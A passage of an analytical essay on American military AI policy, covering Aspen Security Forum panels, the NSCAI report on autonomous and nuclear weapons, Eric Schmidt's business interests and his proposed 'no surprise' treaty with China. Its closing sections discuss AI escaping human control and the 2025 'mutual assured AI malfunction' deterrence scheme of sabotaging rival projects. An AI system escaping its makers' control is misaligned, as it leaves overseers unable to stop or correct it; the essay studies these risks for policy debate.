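Brown's case rested partly on research spending figures. Slides in the Defense Innovation Unit's *Accelerating Commercial Technology for National Security* show American defence research falling from 36 per cent of the world's research spending in 1960 to 4 per cent in 2016. They also show five large technology companies spending $70.5 billion on research, against $6.2 billion for the five largest defence contractors. These figures are good evidence that the Pentagon had to buy from commercial companies, but weaker evidence of American decline, because a share can fall when other countries and industries spend more.

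Another of Brown's figures is doubtful. In 2021 Brown said that federally funded research had fallen from 2 per cent of national income to 0.35 per cent "in national security oriented investments". As Washington Technology quotes it, this seems to compare all federal research with only the part for national security, which would exaggerate the fall. The United States still led China overall in February 2021, though China was closing the gap, according to a summary of a talk by Brown (2021), in *Innovating for National Security*.

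The argument about delay is stronger than these figures. Most of the delay the 2020 panel described was time spent waiting for money. That wait doesn't make weapons safer, and Congress could shorten it without cutting any tests. Brown's wish for fewer people in each decision is riskier, since one of the people removed might have noticed a fault. To show that slowness was the main danger, the speakers would have had to compare it with the danger of fielding AI that didn't work properly, and nobody on the 2020 panel did.

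Several of them stood to gain from faster buying. Tseng, Brose and Lynch worked for young companies that sold technology to the military, and Shield AI advertised the forum's message on its website. Flournoy was managing partner of a consultancy, WestExec Advisors. Brown had no product to sell, but the proposals would have given the Defense Innovation Unit more influence. By 2023 Esper was a partner in a venture capital firm, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2023), though that is weak evidence of Esper's motives in 2020.

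The older contractors' interests were mixed. CSIS's *Defense Innovation, Part 1*, a podcast hosted by Hicks with Brose as a guest, received funding from BAE Systems, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Thales, some of which could lose sales if the Pentagon cut older weapons. None of this makes the complaints false, and Tseng was probably the panel's best witness to how the valley of death affected a small company. But the panel had no weapons tester, no arms control specialist and nobody who doubted that the military should adopt AI faster, and Manuel noted its "heated agreement" in closing.

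Speakers talked about risk throughout the hour, but they meant the risk that an investor might lose money, a prototype might fail or an official's career might suffer. This was also true in the last third of the transcript, including the audience's questions. The first questioner asked how government departments could share good ideas. The second asked who would own a new energy source if research on directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, produced one, and Brown replied by arguing for more federal research. Nobody asked what would happen if Shield AI's software made a mistake, if an autonomous weapon set off a larger fight, or if its operators lost control of it.

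A month after the forum, Esper argued in a speech published by the U.S. Department of Defense that the United States had to lead in the "responsible and ethical development of artificial intelligence". He said that those who first harness such technologies often have a decisive advantage on the battlefield for years.

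## What did Eric Schmidt argue, and how did the 2022 panel describe the danger?

On 22 July 2022 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told the forum that the United States and China needed an agreement about AI but had nobody ready to negotiate one. He feared that each country would see the other's preparations as a threat and respond with preparations of its own. Nobody on the 2020 panel about defence buying had raised that danger. Schmidt had spent much of the previous three years urging Washington to adopt AI faster, mainly as chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI).

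### The AI commission's report

Congress created the commission in the defence authorisation act for 2019 and told it to study national competitiveness, ethics and the risks of military use, among other subjects. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists the 15 members, who were nominated by Congress and the executive branch. Robert Work, the critic of Google's withdrawal from Maven, was vice chair. Northrop (2022) compared the membership to "an exclusive Silicon Valley invitation list" in *The Bridge Builder*, a profile of Schmidt for the magazine *The Wire China*. The members included Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, which opposed Amazon over the Pentagon's cloud contract.

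The commission's final report, published in March 2021, ran to 756 pages, according to *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges* (Miller, 2021). Its main finding was that China could overtake the United States as the leading AI power within ten years "if current trends do not change", and that the American government was not organised to prevent it. The report mentioned China more than 600 times, although Congress had not mentioned the country when it set up the commission.

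The commission wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025. It asked the government to double civilian spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also proposed a technology council under the vice-president, an academy to train digital specialists for government, and enough investment in chip-making to stay at least two generations ahead of China. Northrop reported that 54 pieces of legislation written by the commission had become law by June 2022.

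Jeffrey Ding, a Stanford researcher who followed Chinese AI, told Northrop that the commission had exaggerated the threat. He thought the United States had "an enduring lead", and he did not expect AI to have a huge effect on national security or the economy within a decade. AI's role in the American strikes on Iran in 2026 counts against that prediction, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about the lead.

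### Autonomous weapons, nuclear launch and reliability

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of the report, accepted weapons that complete an attack by themselves once a person has authorised it against a target or group of targets. That person would still be accountable. A weapon that spent a long time in a city might need new authorisation more often than one under water or in space. The Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which had confused officials in 2018, suited the commission because it allowed for this variation.

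The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. States had not agreed on a definition, and they could check compliance only by reading the code inside each other's weapons, which no military was likely to allow. The commission also did not expect Russia or China to keep any promise they made.

Just Security, a law and policy site, replied that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, and that the commission should have looked harder at what this unpredictability meant for civilians. Work later gave an example that shows where the two sides differ. A commander orders the destruction of 50 tanks 150 miles away, and a missile releases 100 guided munitions that choose among them. The commander has made the important decision if the area contains only tanks, but the software also makes one if buses are on the same road.

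The commission was stricter about nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to declare that only a human could authorise their use, and to press Russia and China to do the same. Nobody could verify such a pledge, but the commission thought it would still help, because a government that believed its rivals had kept people in charge would have less reason to automate its own launch decisions. Russia had reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorisation, and in unofficial talks Chinese representatives had hesitated to say China would make the pledge.

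The report was less consistent about reliability. Its fourth chapter said that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure that autonomous weapons were safe and reliable. But NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the seventh chapter, described current AI as often "brittle" near the limits of its competence, which it said were hard to predict. It found traditional testing insufficient and called for "an entirely new type". The commission knew about the problem, since the fourth chapter refers readers to these recommendations, but its confidence in existing procedures seems premature.

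### Schmidt's own case

Schmidt testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 23 February 2021, a week before the report came out, and said he was speaking for himself. In his written testimony, *Emerging Technologies and Defense* (Schmidt, 2021), he called the threat of Chinese leadership in key technologies "a national crisis". He argued that a country that fell behind might never catch up. In telecommunications, for example, each new user makes a network more valuable to the next user, so the first large network tends to keep its lead.

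Schmidt argued that AI would cut the time for a military decision from minutes to seconds, and that people could not stop a drone swarm or an AI-run cyberattack without machines of their own. He wanted the Pentagon to raise its spending on AI research from about $1.5 billion to at least $8 billion by 2025. He also repeated complaints about slow procurement that Aspen audiences had already heard.

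Safety was the last of Schmidt's seven recommendations for the Pentagon. He said that rushing would be counterproductive if it made soldiers lose confidence in AI, and that badly designed autonomous weapons could increase the risk of escalation. He did not explain how the Pentagon could move much faster and also invent the new kind of testing he said it needed.

Schmidt wrote more about escalation a year later, in his spring 2022 essay *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (Schmidt, 2022). He described a state that has no time to assess an incoming cyberattack and so lets an automated system strike back, perhaps before the attack has happened. He also wrote that when two AI weapons met, neither side might know what would follow. He still wanted the United States to win the technology competition, but he also wanted rivals to discuss limits.

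### His business interests

Schmidt had investments in AI, the field on which he advised the government. A CNBC investigation of October 2022, which Newsio reprinted, counted more than 50 investments in AI companies by Schmidt and entities connected to him while he was chairman. Information on these investments was not public. According to Northrop, he owned about $5.3 billion of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company. He was also on the board of Rebellion Defense, Chris Lynch's software company. He had chaired Alphabet's board when Google joined Maven, though he said he had played no part in the Pentagon's choice of Google.

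The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued the commission for its records. Its director of litigation, John Davisson, told Northrop that so much federal AI policy should not be in the hands of one person "who has a vested interest". He also accused the commission of working behind closed doors. In the preface to the NSCAI report, the commission said it had held five public sessions and released more than 2,500 pages of material.

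Schmidt's spokespeople said he had followed all legal and ethical rules. They said the commissioners had generally avoided discussing individual companies and would withdraw from a discussion if they saw a conflict of interest. Northrop found no evidence that the government had favoured any company in which Schmidt had invested.

This answers the charge that Schmidt steered contracts to his own companies, but not the broader charge that he could profit from the commission's work. Its proposals would enlarge the whole AI market, so someone with 50 investments in that market could profit even if no one named a company. In 2022 he also told the news site Axios that antitrust was a domestic matter and "the real issue is we need to compete against China and win", a view that suited his interests as a large Alphabet shareholder.

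In 2019 Schmidt's private foundation put $17 million into a fund with Chinese links, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, which treats the investment as hypocrisy. The investment is awkward for him, but it also fits poorly with the theory that he talked up the Chinese threat purely for money. Gary Rieschel, a venture capitalist who had worked with him on China policy, told Northrop that Schmidt was "100 percent sincere".

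### The panel of 22 July 2022

The session was called "A New Frontier: National Security, Artificial Intelligence, and Misinformation". The Aspen Security Forum's page for it, *A New Frontier* (2022), lists Schmidt as chairman of the AI commission, a public post he no longer held because the commission had closed nine months earlier. By then he chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private advocacy group that he had founded and funded to continue the commission's work. About a dozen of the commission's staff had moved there.

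Anja Manuel moderated the panel. The other speakers were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Senator Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Senate intelligence committee. The forum's page has no transcript, but the blog post *Aspen Security Forum 2022* (Handelman, 2022) links to the Aspen Institute's video. Press reports quote only parts of the discussion.

Asked about morality in technology, Schmidt began by comparing AI with the technology industry of 20 years before. Fox News quotes him as saying, "I was very naive about the impact of what we were doing." He now understood that information was "incredibly powerful", and he thought the government should put more pressure on technology companies to respect the country's values.

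He then imagined a treaty with China on "AI surprises", modelled on the Cold War. By his account, the nuclear powers worked out a "no surprise" rule about nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s, and eventually banned the tests. *AI Could Become Bigger Threat Than Nuclear Weapons, Warns Ex-Google CEO* (Hale, 2022) includes his example that a country launching a missile, even as a test, tells everyone beforehand, and the others watch the launch to train their own missile defences. Countries that distrust each other can follow such a rule because it only requires them to give warning.

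Schmidt expected suspicion to cause harm if there were no such rule. He said Americans saw China as corrupt or Communist and the Chinese saw America as failing, so people on either side might decide that the other was "up to something". Then, he said, "because you're arming or getting ready, you then trigger the other side." Political scientists call this a security dilemma. It can arise even if neither government wants a conflict, since each can believe that its own preparations are defensive.

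Schmidt complained that nobody was working on the problem. He asked who in the American government would take part in such talks, and thought China was an even harder case. "Who do we call?" he asked. Fox News reports that he had looked for the right person without success. This was a fair description of official channels. The commission had found in 2021 that the United States had a regular security dialogue with Russia but not with China, which had resisted one for nearly a decade. Chinese experts had, however, joined several unofficial discussions about the safety of military AI.

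### What Smith and Warner said

Smith talked about information operations, which are organised attempts by governments to influence or mislead people abroad. He called the Russians the most prolific, the Chinese the most sophisticated and the Iranians "the most angry", mainly at American allies.

Warner said that the United States had helped create the problem in the 1990s by walking away from efforts to write international rules for cyberspace. He wanted a debate about attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. He asked whether the government should need less proof before acting against hackers who brought down a health care system. A lower standard would allow a faster response and might deter some attackers. It would also increase the risk of punishing the wrong country, the kind of mistake Schmidt was worried about.

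Smith agreed that cyberspace needed stronger norms. Some people asked why a country should make rules that others would break, and he answered that people had broken every rule ever made: "That's why we have police forces and courts." The comparison is weak on enforcement, because no police force can arrest a government, but a rule at least lets other countries agree that someone has broken it.

Warner also wanted to rebuild chip manufacturing. He said the American share had fallen from about 33 per cent to 10 or 11 per cent in roughly a decade. The Washington Times (2022), reporting on the same session, quotes Smith as saying that the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, inflation and climate change had put people under stress. Warner was more cheerful and called talk of democracy's demise "way overstated".

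In these press reports, Schmidt discussed AI, while Smith and Warner discussed cyberattacks, chips and the condition of democracy. The reports don't quote Smith or Warner on AI specifically, though the recording may include such remarks.

### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

*The Independent* headlined its report *Google's former head says AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons* (Smith, 2022), but neither it nor the other reports quote Schmidt saying that. His closest quoted remark is "AI is that powerful". His quoted comparison is mostly about diplomacy. He argues that rivals once agreed on rules for a dangerous technology and might do so again.

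Vice's *Eric Schmidt Thinks AI Is as Powerful as Nukes* interpreted Schmidt's remarks as a call for mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. AI Business' *Eric Schmidt calls for superpowers to adopt a Cold War approach* likewise reported that he wanted a "deterrence treaty". But deterrence makes a country afraid to attack, whereas a no-surprise rule gives it advance notice so that it doesn't think it is under attack.

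Schmidt's account of the history was imprecise. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Much of the notification he admired came after the test ban. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to give notice of some missile launches, and in 1988 to give notice of many more.

Vice objected that the nuclear agreements had followed decades of explosions and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which showed everyone what the weapons could do. AI had done nothing comparable by 2022. On this view, governments would not accept serious limits until AI had caused a catastrophe. Vice also thought Schmidt had chosen the wrong danger, because the real trouble with AI was that it reproduced the biases of the people who made it.

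In his own essay, Schmidt raised a more technical objection. Inspectors can count warheads and know their explosive power, but an AI system's abilities change, and once trained it can run on fairly small machines, where anyone can copy it. Schmidt wrote that detecting such a system, or proving its absence, was "difficult or impossible with present technology".

Civilian use makes this even harder. Nuclear warheads have no civilian use, so a government can keep them under military control. Private companies build most AI, and the same computer vision program can inspect factory parts or look for tanks. A treaty limited to weapons would miss civilian programs that an army could adapt in secret, but extending it to every such program would affect much of the economy.

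The best reply is that a first agreement would not have to solve these problems. Schmidt's essay proposed that the United States begin by talking with China or Russia in general terms about what each was doing, to develop a common vocabulary and some idea of each other's red lines. The commission suggested rules for encounters between autonomous machines, modelled on the 1972 agreement that American and Soviet navies used to avoid incidents at sea. Neither proposal requires anyone to count AI systems. The first test ban came 18 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, so even a catastrophe did not produce quick agreement, which is a reason to start talking before one happens.

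The comparison is therefore a reason to hold talks, but it is of little use in deciding what a treaty should contain. A missile launch has a date and a place, but a company may not know what a new AI system can do until months after training it. In the quoted remarks, Schmidt does not say when the company's government should notify anyone.

### Rivalry and loss of control

The danger Schmidt described at Aspen came from rivalry between states. Governments could misread each other and cause harm even if every AI system did exactly what its operators wanted. None of the press reports quotes anyone on the panel discussing the separate danger of loss of control, in which a system does something its makers did not intend and cannot stop.

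A journalist asked Schmidt directly about the danger on 12 September 2022, at a briefing on the Special Competitive Studies Project's new report. In the transcript, the Project for Media and National Security's *AI and National Security Report* (2022), he mentions the Terminator films and says that such robots are not "what we should be worried about". He thought the biggest danger was the use of AI to design biological weapons, followed by cyberattacks and then misinformation.

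His reason was that people still chose each system's objective function, the goal or score it is designed to maximise. He argued that a system could escape human control only if it could choose its own objective function. He added that many people expected this within a couple of decades.

But a system can do harm while pursuing exactly the goal people gave it, if they described that goal badly. Schmidt gave an example later in the same briefing, imagining a commander who orders a city destroyed and a computer that does it "in some horrific way". His essay had also warned that AI cyber weapons might spread well beyond their intended targets. He took unpredictable weapons seriously, but in 2022 he did not regard AI escaping its makers as a near-term problem.

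### Deterrence by sabotage

Schmidt again proposed a no-surprise treaty at a later event of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. Jaworek, who works there, quotes him as saying that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward". Schmidt then co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes a theory of deterrence for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at most intellectual work.

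The paper's central idea is "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A government that expected this would not make the attempt. The paper therefore opposes an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. A congressional commission had proposed such a project the year before, according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (Nolan, 2025). Schmidt and his co-authors deny that they advocate attacks, and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between the major powers.

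At Aspen, Schmidt had wanted to keep one side's preparations from triggering a reaction by the other. In the 2025 paper, the expectation of that reaction keeps the peace. According to the paper, rivals would have reason to intervene whether they feared that the project would succeed or that a loss of control would end in "omnicide", the death of everyone.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the scheme would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. The first condition is a somewhat easier form of the verification problem in Schmidt's 2022 essay, because a large data centre is harder to hide than a copied program. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that mutual threats would slow both sides down, but warns that they could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, missile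 strikes would be the only threat left, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".
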